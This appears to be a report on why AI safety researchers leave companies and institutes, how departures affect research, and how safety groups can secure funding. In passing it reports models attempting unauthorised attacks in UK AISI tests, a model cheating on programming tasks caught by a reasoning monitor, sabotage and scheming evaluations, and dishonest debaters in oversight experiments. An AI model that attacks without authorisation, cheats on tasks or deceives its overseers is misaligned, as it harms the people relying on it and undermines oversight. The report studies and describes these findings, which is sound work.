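Disagreement over a company's priorities is the reason that gets the most attention. Leike cited it and also complained about compute. *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (Entrepreneur, 2026) reports that Hitzig had "deep reservations" about OpenAI's advertising plans. Kalinowski objected to how OpenAI had handled a deal with the Pentagon (Michigan Public, *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal*, 2026). Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said, "Neither company is acting responsibly" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026).

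Former staff have repeatedly cited limits on publishing. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of AGI and said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish. Brundage wrote when he left that OpenAI's prominence had made it hard to publish on everything he thought important. At Google DeepMind, retention worsened while the company was tightening its publication rules. Zeki's researchers suspect a connection, but rivals were also making very large offers at the time.

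Pay also matters, although few people mention it in their farewell posts. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Fortune that people left because of cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft and the chance to get shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before their stock market listings, along with low morale and frustration at Google's position in the AI race. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

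Other staff leave jobs they like. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving calls UK AISI his favourite job so far and says he is returning to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. He also wanted to found a nonprofit, now called Resolution, partly to do research that AI companies neglect. He thinks their safety teams tend to pursue a narrow range of strategies. Two members of UK AISI's alignment team became co-founders, and Irving remains an adviser to the institute.

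These accounts are not a sound basis for estimating what share of staff left for each reason. Most people who leave never explain why in public, and those who do may omit reasons that would annoy a former employer or embarrass themselves. Sharma wrote in his letter about how hard it was to let values govern actions at Anthropic, but did not say which actions he meant.

### Pay gaps

Government jobs pay the least. UK AISI usually pays technical staff £65,000 to £145,000 (about $87,000 to $193,000), and most US civil servants cannot earn more than about $200,000. Pensions narrow the gap a little. UK AISI contributes 28.97% of base salary, excluding the technical allowance. If half of a £145,000 package were base salary, the contribution would be about £21,000 a year.

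In June 2025 Meta was reportedly offering some AI researchers more than $2 million a year, about ten times the top of UK AISI's usual pay range. Such offers go to a few sought-after people and are a poor guide to what a typical safety researcher earns.

Shares can matter more than salary. The estimated value of the Anthropic founders' pledged shares rose more than fivefold between January and late November 2026. If an employee's shares rose in proportion, a holding worth $500,000 in January would have been worth about $2.8 million by late November. Nonprofits have no shares to offer, though some pay far higher salaries than a government could. There seems to be no current survey of nonprofit pay.

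Pay does not fully explain why staff move. Meta was losing people to OpenAI and Anthropic despite its offers, and Anthropic had the best retention in SignalFire's data even though its chief executive refused to match Meta's pay. Fortune (2025) reports that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Anthropic may find it harder to keep staff from spring 2027, when many employees will be free to sell most of their shares. Some could then afford to retire, start an organisation or take a job at a nonprofit.

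### Publicity and silence

Headlines report far more people leaving safety jobs than starting them. Coxon's posts about resigning reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Irving left DeepMind in December 2023 and started work at UK AISI the following April. He explained the move in a Twitter thread and in a post on the institute's website, *Why I joined AISI*, which says that he had been uneasy doing safety work that might also speed up AI, and that all but one of the people he consulted advised him to go.

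Headlines also make coincidences look like a trend. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so turnover of 11% would mean nearly 600 departures a year, or about eleven a week. Tech Brew (2026) accepts that turnover at big technology firms is normal but argues that several prominent exits within a few days in February pointed to a deeper ethical problem. The departing employees' criticisms are better evidence of such a problem than the number of exits, which included two xAI co-founders whom Elon Musk implied he had pushed out.

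Resignations can also understate how many people disagree with their employer. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who lead safety teams at Anthropic, publicly supported some of Coxon's claims and stayed. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development, and most of them presumably stayed in their jobs.

Some former employees could not speak freely. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company then released former employees from the promise unless it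 had made the same promise to them.

That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had contained similar terms, and said it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. Public accounts of departures before mid-2024 are therefore especially unreliable, because former employees who said nothing may have had no complaint or may have signed such an agreement. Even people who signed nothing have a reason to keep their criticism private if they still own a company's shares or hope to work with it again.

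## What staff departures do to research

When a safety researcher resigns, the work may stop, colleagues may continue it, or the researcher may take it to a new employer. Turnover figures can't show which of these happened.

### How a departure can harm or help

A departing researcher takes away tacit knowledge, the know-how that people never write down. Resolution, the nonprofit that Geoffrey Irving started after leaving UK AISI, describes much of this as judgement about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. People acquire it through long experience and close mentoring. A successor can read the old papers and code, but will not find in them the ideas that somebody tried for two weeks and gave up on.

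Teams can also lose the person who argued for their budget, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did when Ilya Sutskever left the company. Collaborators have to find new partners. Former employees can no longer run experiments on the company's unreleased models, and Resolution expects AI companies to be reluctant to share their newest models with outside groups that lack strong security.

Departing staff also take their ideas elsewhere, start new organisations, and leave gaps that newcomers can fill. Irving told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that many safety researchers at AI companies should move to governments or nonprofits. He argues that the companies already have a lot of safety researchers, so colleagues would partly make up for one person's absence, and that person could add more elsewhere. He thinks it would probably be bad if they all left together.

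Coefficient Giving also believes that many people at the leading AI companies could have more impact by starting their own projects, and it offers to fund some of them. Irving is hiring and Coefficient is looking for founders, so both have an interest in this view. Their argument depends on how well a team copes when someone leaves, which researchers have studied in other fields.

### What happens to the people left behind

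The best evidence comes from biomedical research. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active. They followed the medical school professors who had written papers with these scientists and compared them with similar professors whose eminent co-authors were still alive.

After a scientist died, their co-authors' output, weighted by journal influence, fell by 5–8% and did not recover. The drop became statistically significant only after three or four years. Two likely reasons for the delay are that co-authors could keep using the scientist's last ideas for a while and that their existing grants had not yet run out.

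Close and recent collaborators did only slightly worse than occasional ones, and the difference could have been due to chance. Working at the same institution also made little difference. The loss was largest, at 12.2%, among the quarter of co-authors whose research topics were closest to the dead scientist's. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the co-authors had mainly lost a source of ideas. *Attack Resilience of the Evolving Scientific Collaboration Network* supports this. Most scientific partnerships are short, and the paper finds that collaborators went on forming and ending them much as they would have otherwise.

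Inventors seem to lose more when a collaborator dies. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (*Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, 2018) used US tax and patent records to follow people whose co-inventor had died young. Eight years later, the survivors had 15% fewer citation-weighted patents and earned 4% less than comparable inventors. The effect came mostly from close-knit teams whose members had learned over time how to work together. A safety team at an AI company is probably more like these teams than like professors at different universities who sometimes write a paper together.

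Fabian Waldinger studied scientists whom the Nazi government dismissed from German universities from 1933, most of them because they were Jewish. Many continued their research abroad, so their departures resemble a change of employer more than deaths do. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), he found that the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed in Germany published no less when their departments lost colleagues, even very distinguished ones. But an earlier version of the study reported that losing a co-author of average quality cut output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry.

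Doctoral students depended more on the professors around them. Waldinger's *Quality Matters* (2010) used the same dismissals to study mathematics departments. A one-standard-deviation increase in faculty quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points. Departures of senior researchers may therefore do the most harm to people who are still learning, and counting only the senior staff's own papers would leave out that harm.

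Waldinger also compared the loss of people with the loss of buildings in *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016). Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction lasted. When Allied bombing destroyed 10% of a department's facilities, output fell by 0.05 standard deviations and later recovered. AI safety research may depend more on equipment than German physics did in the 1930s, but buying more chips is easier than replacing an experienced team.

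### What happens to the field

A research field can do well after losing a leading scientist, even if the people closest to that scientist do badly. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, about two-fifths of them suddenly. They identified each scientist's narrow fields from the content of papers, then compared those fields with similar ones whose leading scientist had survived.

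Papers by the dead scientist's collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11 of every 100 papers in these fields. Those 11 would fall to about 9 and the other 89 would rise to about 97, so total output would increase slightly.

The extra papers came largely from people who had worked in other fields, and were unusually likely to become highly cited. These newcomers seem to have stayed away earlier because they were reluctant to challenge the leading scientist, and there was little sign that the scientist had used control over funding or journals to keep them out. Fewer newcomers entered fields where the scientist's old collaborators had influence over grants and publication.

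Something similar could happen in public AI safety research. If a leading figure in interpretability moved to another subject, people with different ideas might be more willing to try them. This is less likely inside an AI company, because a team leader's resignation doesn't give outsiders access to the company's private models. Executives decide whether to replace the leader, and with whom.

The places that took in dismissed scientists also gained. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, found that patenting by US inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields of chemistry, compared with the fields of other German chemists. The émigrés raised patenting mostly by attracting new people to their fields.

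Evidence from ordinary businesses is broader but weaker. *Turnover Rates and Organizational Performance* (Park and Shaw, 2013) combined 110 samples of organisations and found a correlation of −0.15 between turnover and performance, so differences in turnover accounted for only about 2% of the differences in performance. The direction of causation is also unclear, because departures can harm performance and poor performance can lead staff to leave.

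### Why a resignation differs from a death

Economists study researchers' sudden deaths because their timing is unrelated to how well the research was going. If a group's output then falls by more than a similar group's, the death is the most likely cause. Resignations are harder to interpret. Members of the Superalignment team, for example, left after months without enough compute, and their research would probably have slowed even if they had all stayed.

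People who resign can also keep contributing. According to *Reflections on AISI*, Irving planned to continue advising UK AISI and help it recruit senior researchers, including a successor. People who resign usually have time to hand over their work, and their former colleagues can read what they publish next.

But a researcher who resigns can recruit former colleagues to a new organisation, so studies of deaths could understate the old employer's loss from a resignation. They probably overstate the loss to the whole field. Waldinger's émigrés are a better match because they moved rather than died, although they fled persecution, and the colleagues they left behind worked under a dictatorship.

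Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, such as particle physics, where expensive equipment draws researchers into a few very large teams. Safety research on the newest AI models is moving toward that structure.

### Superalignment's research after May 2024

OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on three main problems. The best known was weak-to-strong generalisation, the question of whether a weaker supervisor can bring out the full abilities of a stronger model. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so the team used a small model supervising a large one as a stand-in.

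Burns, Izmailov, Kirchner and colleagues published the main experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* in December 2023. They trained a model of about GPT-2's ability on a task, had it label new examples, and then trained GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. They measured success as follows:

share of gap recovered = (GPT-4's score with weak labels − weak model's score) ÷ (GPT-4's score with correct labels − weak model's score)

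If the weak model scored 60%, and GPT-4 scored 90% when trained on correct labels and 75% when trained on the weak model's labels, the share of the gap recovered would be one half. That was roughly the typical result on language tasks. A method that gave more weight to GPT-4's own confident answers raised the share to nearly 80%. Results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to how companies train their products.

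At least seven of the paper's twelve authors had left OpenAI by August 2024. Jan Leike, Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner went to Anthropic, where Leike said his new team would work on weak-to-strong generalisation, scalable oversight and automated alignment research. At least two authors, Bowen Baker and Leo Gao, stayed at OpenAI and continued to publish safety research.

The weak-to-strong work continued at Anthropic. In June 2025 Burns and Leike co-wrote *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen and colleagues), which describes a training method that needs no weak supervisor. The method searches for a set of labels that are consistent with one another and that the model can predict well, then trains the model on them. On some tests it did as well as training on correct labels. OpenAI had also released code for the original experiment, and EleutherAI, a nonprofit, ran similar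 tests on models that anyone can download.

OpenAI's closest later work is *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., 2025), in which GPT-4o read the written reasoning of a more capable model and often detected when that model was cheating on programming tasks. This addresses the same concern with a different method, one that is easier to use in a current product.

The team's second problem was scalable oversight, which means helping people check AI work they could not judge alone. In June 2024 OpenAI published *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues), about a model that found more faults in code than paid human reviewers did. In July it published *Prover-Verifier Games* (Kirchner and colleagues), about training a model to write solutions that a weaker model could check. Leike is an author of both papers, so much of the work must have been done before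 he left in May. A count of OpenAI's papers that summer would have made the team look productive, although the company had already closed it.

Automated interpretability, the third problem, uses AI to explain what happens inside AI. In 2023, shortly before the Superalignment team was formed, some of its future members used GPT-4 to write explanations for all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. Most of the explanations were poor. In June 2024 Gao and colleagues published *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, which broke GPT-4's internal activity into 16 million features that might be easier to understand. Gao stayed at OpenAI and in November 2025 was the first author of a paper on models designed to be easier to interpret.

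The nonprofits EleutherAI and Transluce also developed automated explanations in 2024. They could build on OpenAI's published methods and use openly available models, so this research was much less vulnerable to resignations than work that required access to GPT-4.

All three lines of research continued after the team disbanded, and people outside OpenAI now work on each of them. But Anthropic had its own scalable oversight and interpretability research before Leike arrived, and might have published similar papers without its new recruits. The Superalignment team also had a four-year plan, for which OpenAI had promised a great deal of compute. Papers on the same topics do not show that anyone is carrying out that plan at that scale.

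### From UK AISI to Resolution

A larger group moved together in 2026. Irving announced in May that he was leaving UK AISI, and a nonprofit called Sequent, later renamed Resolution, launched in June. Its founding team includes Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from UK AISI's alignment team, and Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi from Timaeus. More researchers from both groups joined them. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

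The two groups had already worked together and thought their research fitted together. Timaeus uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to study how neural networks learn. This might show when to intervene in a model's training, and UK AISI's work on scalable oversight might show what the intervention should be. Resolution argues that separate organisations might exchange ideas only every six months, which is too slow if superintelligence could arrive within a few years. The study of inventors gives some support to keeping close-knit teams together, though it does not test mergers.

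Irving has continued to work on some research problems after changing employers. At OpenAI, he hired Beth Barnes, who ran experiments in which people debated physics questions before a judge who did not know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the mistake. Irving told 80,000 Hours that there is still no good solution, and that the problem could affect any method in which AI models help to supervise themselves. Scalable oversight, including debate, is now one of Resolution's research areas.

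Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, and Resolution announced it in the second week of July, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). The $160 million is a maximum. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides it into a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on successful hiring and the need for compute. Totals for 2026 that include the whole grant may therefore turn out too high.

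Even the base is more than UK AISI's entire annual budget and falls within the $100–150 million that Resolution originally hoped to raise. The announcement doesn't specify how many years the grant covers. If Resolution had 60 staff and each cost $500,000 a year, the base would last about three and a half years, with nothing left for compute, on which Resolution plans to spend heavily.

At UK AISI, the researchers worked for an institute with a government budget and long-term funding commitments. They now depend on Resolution's single funder, though Resolution intends to look for others once it can show results. Its founders considered joining an AI company, but wanted to be free to speak out if they found alignment harder than companies hoped.

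### What UK AISI still does on alignment

UK AISI continues to test whether AI models behave as their developers intend. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised attack during a UK AISI test.

This work seems to have depended little on the people who left. UK AISI's Red Team, which is separate from the alignment team, did the earlier research on whether models would sabotage safety work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, found no confirmed sabotage by the four models tested. None of its five authors is on Resolution's founding team.

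It is harder to tell what happened to the UK AI Security Institute's research on making models aligned in the first place. In August the institute's website still offered grantees help from its alignment team but did not list how many people remained on it. The institute's blog had carried little on alignment theory before the departures, so the lack of such posts since then is weak evidence of any change.

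By August UK AISI also no longer expected to run another round of the Alignment Project in 2026. The alignment team had run the project, so losing several of its members could well have made another round harder. But in 2026 the government also reorganised the department that housed the institute, and UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that the institute appointed Henry de Zoete as its new director in August. Any of these changes could have affected the decision.

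Resolution is changing the approach to the work, not just continuing it with more money. Irving said that UK AISI's alignment team had focused on bringing more people into the field, whereas Resolution relies more on AI to automate research. Resolution has a small budget for grants to others, while UK AISI's project had funded 60 teams.

Junior researchers may lose out from the move. Irving said UK AISI finds it much easier to hire talented junior people than senior ones, and that its staff sometimes need advice from more experienced people. Resolution doesn't plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentoring, and admits that it may make the shortage of senior researchers worse for other organisations. Waldinger's results for doctoral students suggest that the effects could last for years, well after UK AISI has filled the vacancies.

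### When grantmakers leave

A grantmaker's departure can affect many research groups at once. The grantmaker may know why a project changed direction or which applicant needs an answer before a postdoc's contract ends, and a successor has to learn this from files and new conversations.

Michael Belinsky left Schmidt Sciences for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026, about two months after two of Schmidt's calls for proposals, on trustworthy AI and interpretability, had closed. According to Manifund, the awards from both were overdue by 1 November, while decisions on a third call, on multi-agent safety, were not yet late.

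Given the timing, the vacancy may have caused the delay, but other explanations are just as possible. The calls may have attracted too many applications, or Schmidt may have chosen the winners without announcing them. Schmidt also seems to have made wider management changes, since its job advertisements refer to an unnamed director of its AI institute. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had delays that year too, which it attributed to its own process and not to anyone's departure.

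Coefficient lost three long-serving AI strategists in 2025, and its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding more than doubled that year. That total is a poor measure of the harm done by the departures, because the strategists' job was to decide what mattered. They did not necessarily choose those grants, and the money could have been better spent with their advice.

Belinsky's experience may also be useful at the OpenAI Foundation, which has a small team and a lot of money to give away. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, several of its managers likewise planned to keep making grants part-time elsewhere. An applicant who had spent months explaining a project to one of them could benefit if the new employer funds the same kind of research.

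### How to measure the effect

The Superalignment and Resolution cases show where people and ideas went, but not what would have happened if nobody had left. OpenAI might have dropped the research anyway, and UK AISI might have cancelled its second round even with its alignment team intact. It may also be too early to judge either case, since the deaths studied in *Superstar Extinction* took three or four years to have a clear effect. The Superalignment team closed in May 2024, and Resolution launched only in June 2026.

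A better study would start with everyone who has published technical AI safety research since about 2018 and record where they worked each year. It would then match people who lost a close collaborator with others who had the same kind of employer, similar seniority and a similar publication record, but whose collaborators stayed. The estimate would be:

effect = change in output of those who lost a collaborator − change in output of the matched group

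Suppose the first group's output fell from 3 papers a year to 2.4, while the matched group's rose from 3 to 3.3. The estimated loss would be 0.9 papers a year, which is the first group's drop of 0.6 plus the 0.3 it would have gained had it grown like the matched group. A before-and-after comparison of the first group alone would give only 0.6.

Matching would not remove the problem that people leave troubled teams. Researchers could separately study departures unrelated to the work, such as those caused by a partner's job, an illness or a visa refusal. Anthropic's stock market listing may provide another test, because some employees will probably leave once they can sell their shares. Teams with more long-serving staff should lose more people for this reason, whether or not their research is going well. The test would be imperfect, because new wealth could also change how hard the remaining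 staff work.

The number of researchers is a bigger obstacle. The table shows how many people each group would need for a simple comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, assuming that a typical researcher publishes three papers a year, with a standard deviation of three.

| Fall in output | Study that found an effect of about this size | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
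| 8% | Co-authors of life scientists who died suddenly | 2,450 |
| 15% | Inventors who lost a co-inventor | 700 |
| 21% | Collaborators' papers in a dead scientist's field | 370 |

The field had about 600 full-time technical researchers in 2025, too few to fill two groups of 370. Following the same people over several years would reduce the number needed, but an effect of 8% would probably still be too small to detect. A study of all machine learning researchers could be large enough, and could include a comparison of safety researchers with the rest.

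Counting papers would also miss much of what matters. A team that loses its leader may publish as much as before but switch to easier problems, and a company can continue research but stop publishing it. The study would need to track the topics of papers as well as their number, and ideally ask teams which projects they had abandoned. AI companies and safety institutes could make this much easier by keeping a dated list of projects and the people working on them, and letting outside researchers see it after a few years.

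## Ways to make funding and teams last

Keeping a dated list of projects takes almost no effort, and it would help teams recover from resignations and help outsiders study them. Most other safeguards are expensive. An organisation that saves money, or turns down a funder it might come to depend on, does less research this year but has a better chance of surviving the next few.

### Multi-year grants

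A group with several years of general support doesn't have to raise money again every year, and it can offer people jobs that last longer than one budget period. The drawback is mainly for the funder, which can't easily move the money if better work comes along. Project grants tend to be shorter. In a 2025 call for research on AI evaluations, Open Philanthropy expected them to last between six months and two years.

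Two of the largest recent multi-year grants came from Coefficient Giving, which recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three for Epoch AI. Redwood gets more per year, about $35 million, but has to secure its next grant a year sooner.

Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists $22.7 million of general support from Coefficient in October 2026. That is almost exactly a third of the three-year total of $68 million, so Coefficient is probably paying one year at a time. If so, Epoch is relying on a promise for the other two years, as FTX's grantees were. Coefficient could remove that risk by paying everything at the start, but then it would be hard to stop the funding if the work went badly.

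A long grant secures an organisation's income, but its staff may still leave. When Coefficient described the Redwood grant in September 2026, it singled out the work of Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt. METR also lists him among its technical staff. It is unclear whether he has left Redwood or works for both.

### Several funders

Having several funders protects a group when one of them changes its mind, as long as the others contribute substantial amounts. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical research and runs workshops for the field, secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main supporters were Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Fund and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University.

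FAR.AI did not give each funder's share, but Coefficient's was probably the largest. Schmidt gave only about $10 million to all of AI safety that year, and the AI Safety Fund started with little more than that. FAR.AI also makes grants to academics, and according to its *Grantmaking* page, that money came from a $12 million grant from Coefficient.

The list of funders quickly went out of date. Manifund reports that by November 2026 the AI Safety Fund seemed to be winding down and Schmidt had no AI safety call open. FAR.AI had planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. If Coefficient stopped funding it after that growth, the remaining funders would have to support a team twice the size.

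Epoch names nine donors, but Coefficient gave about $48 million, or 96%, of the $50 million for which Epoch publishes amounts. The number of funders is a poor measure of a group's financial security. It is more useful to work out how long the group could continue without its largest funder.

METR has spread its funding more widely. It names more than a dozen supporters, including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Pew, Packard and UK AISI. Coefficient is not on the list, though METR says it has many other supporters.

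METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. Its head, Beth Barnes, had earlier written in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to such donations if they came from people below senior level and made up less than half of its funding. The stricter rule makes METR's findings easier to trust, but it also keeps METR from receiving any of the billions that Anthropic's staff have pledged.

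Having many funders makes a group's funding more secure, but it also takes staff time. If each funder's application and report took a senior researcher two weeks a year, six funders would take twelve weeks a year.

### Reserves and runway

Reserves give an organisation time to find new money. Suppose a group that spends $6 million a year loses its main funder and has $1.5 million a year in other income. It is then short by $375,000 a month. Reserves of $4.5 million would last twelve months, and reserves of $2 million would last a little over five.

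The table compares those periods with recent decision times, based on Manifund's bulletin. The last column shows how long a grant of the size given would cover the group's shortfall.

| Where the group could apply | Size of grant | Time to a decision | Shortfall covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot rapid grant | Up to $20,000 | 5 days on average | Under 2 days |
| BlueDot seed grant | Up to $200,000 | About 4 weeks | Up to 16 days |
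| Transformative AI Fund | Usually $10,000–150,000 | 6–8 weeks, currently longer | Up to 12 days |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | Varies | About 2 months | Varies |
| Coefficient's open calls | Varies | Up to 3 months | Varies |
| SFF's 2026 main round | $549,000 on average | Just over 5 months | About 6 weeks |

BlueDot and the Transformative AI Fund make the quickest grants, but these are meant for individuals and new projects and are far too small for the group. Coefficient can decide on a large grant in under two weeks, but that doesn't help if Coefficient is the funder that left. With $2 million in reserve, the group would run out of money at about the time SFF answered, even if it had applied on the day it lost its funder. A reserve of $4.5 million would let it survive one rejection and apply elsewhere.

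Both groups would need to keep some money for closing costs, such as notice pay and leases. If those costs came to $1 million, the larger reserve would last about nine months and the smaller one less than three. If each group could immediately stop buying compute that made up $1.5 million of its yearly spending, its monthly shortfall would drop to $250,000. With nothing set aside for closing, the larger reserve would then last eighteen months and the smaller one eight.

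The $4.5 million reserve equals nine months of the group's spending, so building it means giving up a lot of research. Donors may also wonder why they should give to an organisation with that much in the bank.

Where the reserve is invested also matters. Epoch holds AI and semiconductor shares as part of a diversified portfolio, so that it will have more to spend when its work matters most. But a crash in AI shares could shrink Epoch's savings just as its donors become poorer.

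An endowment goes further, because the organisation spends only the investment return and keeps the capital. At a return of 4% after inflation, the group would need $112.5 million to replace its lost $4.5 million a year permanently. That is slightly more than the guaranteed part of Coefficient's grant to Resolution. No AI safety research group appears to fund itself from an endowment, and few donors who expect powerful AI soon would want to pay for one. An endowed professorship is more realistic, since $5 million at the same return would provide $200,000 a year.

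### Saving or spending now

Coefficient is encouraging grantees it trusts to spend more, including on compute and competitive salaries. Most of its grants of over $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026. If powerful AI arrives within a few years, money still unspent by then will have done little good. If it doesn't, grantees will have larger payrolls to keep funding.

A simple formula makes the disagreement clearer. If a dollar of research today is worth 1, then:

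value of a dollar saved = (1 − p) × (q × r + (1 − q) × s)

Here p is the chance that powerful AI arrives first and makes the saved dollar worthless, and q is the chance that the group loses its main funder if powerful AI doesn't arrive first. r is the value of a dollar that keeps the team together after losing that funder, and s is the value of a dollar spent later in normal times.

Suppose q is 20%, r is 5 and s is 0.8. If p is 20%, a saved dollar is worth 1.31, so the group should save. If p is 50%, it is worth only 0.82, so the group should spend. The two choices are equally good when p is about 39%. These inputs are invented, but they show how two sensible people could disagree about saving only because they expect powerful AI at different times. The formula slightly understates the value of saving, because a group that saw powerful AI coming could spend its reserve quickly.

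*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* predicts that the field will receive far more money in the coming years. If it does, other donors could pay for research in 2029, and a dollar saved for that research now would be worth less. But the new donations are most likely to fall short if AI shares crash, which is when groups would need their reserves.

Coefficient's head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking says most of Coefficient's work in these areas would be worth doing even if powerful AI took much longer to arrive. That is a good reason to fund the work, but it doesn't resolve the concern about paying staff.

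A large funder could hold one reserve for all its grantees. This would take less money than separate reserves because the grantees would rarely all need help at once. It would protect them well against a late government grant or the closure of a small foundation, but not against the failure of the large funder itself.

A group that depends on one funder should therefore keep enough of its own money to get through a slow application and still close properly if it is rejected. For the group in the example, six months of shortfall plus $1 million of closing costs comes to $3.25 million. The case for spending any money above that amount is strong if powerful AI may be only a few years away.

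### Selling services and becoming a company

Paid work brings in money that doesn't depend on a donor's priorities. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming (secretly pursuing goals their developers did not intend), has moved a long way toward paid work. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit (Apollo Research, 2026). It expected demand for its tests to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply.

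Apollo raised money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y and set up a separate team to sell tools for monitoring AI agents. It paid its former nonprofit for the intellectual property it took with it, at a price an outside firm assessed. Donations will still pay for its governance work and some of its research.

Investors may push a company like Apollo towards whatever sells best. To guard against that, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the first to hold it. Apollo will add a second such seat if the board grows to six, but the other four directors could still outvote these two.

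Luthien, a smaller nonprofit, also chose to become a company. It complained that grants moved more slowly than the market it wanted to influence, and it was still waiting for the US tax authorities to make donations to it tax-deductible.

*AI safety needs startups* argues that revenue is a reality check, because people buy only what they want. This argument is fair but limited. Companies will pay for a tool that monitors their coding agents, but hardly anyone will pay for research on AI systems that don't exist yet.

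FAR.AI is a nonprofit that sells services. According to *We are committed to transparency*, it charges for-profit AI developers market rates where practical, and has turned down contracts that would have restricted its right to publish. It also limits its income from these developers to 10% of its total revenue. Under the same rule, the group in the runway example could earn up to $600,000 a year from AI companies while its total income was $6 million, but only about $150,000 after losing its main funder. The rule protects independence, but it lowers the limit on sales to AI companies when a group loses other funding and most needs the money.

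### Laws and levies

A law can stop a minister from closing or renaming a public body at will, which is the main attraction of the bill to put CAISI into law. In the UK, the campaign group ControlAI has proposed turning UK AISI into an independent regulator with power to enforce safety standards. The regulator would have been under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the government has since abolished, but a regulator with its own legal powers could probably have survived that change more easily than an ordinary part of the department. However, a regulator's staff would have to police the companies they test, and those companies might then share less with them voluntarily.

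A levy can provide the money that legal status doesn't. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It charges the office's running costs to AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the most computationally demanding models. A developer that doesn't pay may not operate such a model in the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 January 2027.

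If the office cost $10 million a year and five developers shared the bill equally, each would pay $2 million. If one dropped out, the other four would pay $2.5 million each, and the office would lose no funding. A company also has less influence through a compulsory charge than through a gift, because it can't threaten to stop paying.

New York's new levy funds oversight rather than research. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, earlier versions of the bill had no such charge, and California's AI safety law doesn't have one either.

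A similar levy could pay for research. At its rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would spend about $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure. A 0.1% levy on that spending would raise about $40 million a year from Anthropic alone, nearly half of UK AISI's budget. AI companies would presumably fight it, and the income would fall if they cut their spending.

A government could instead reward companies for doing more safety research themselves, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) proposes. Companies would like this better, but taxpayers would bear the cost and executives would still choose the research. Officials would also have to decide what counts as safety work, and companies would have good reason to claim that as much of their ordinary work as possible qualifies.

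### Written commitments

An AI company can protect its safety team by promising it a definite amount of compute. OpenAI's 20% promise was too vague to do this. A better promise would name a share of a particular total, such as 6% of all research compute in every quarter, and let an outsider check the figures. The team would then know about a shortfall within three months. However, the company would have to leave that compute with the safety team even when a product launch needed it.

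Outside testers need similar promises about access. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that they can't test models meaningfully without the same access as employees, because the problems behind incidents like the Hugging Face breach arise well before a model is finished. METR takes no company money but uses large amounts of free computing from AI companies in its research. A written notice period, say six months, would give a group like METR time to finish its work or change its plans if a company withdrew its support.

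### Keeping what a team knows

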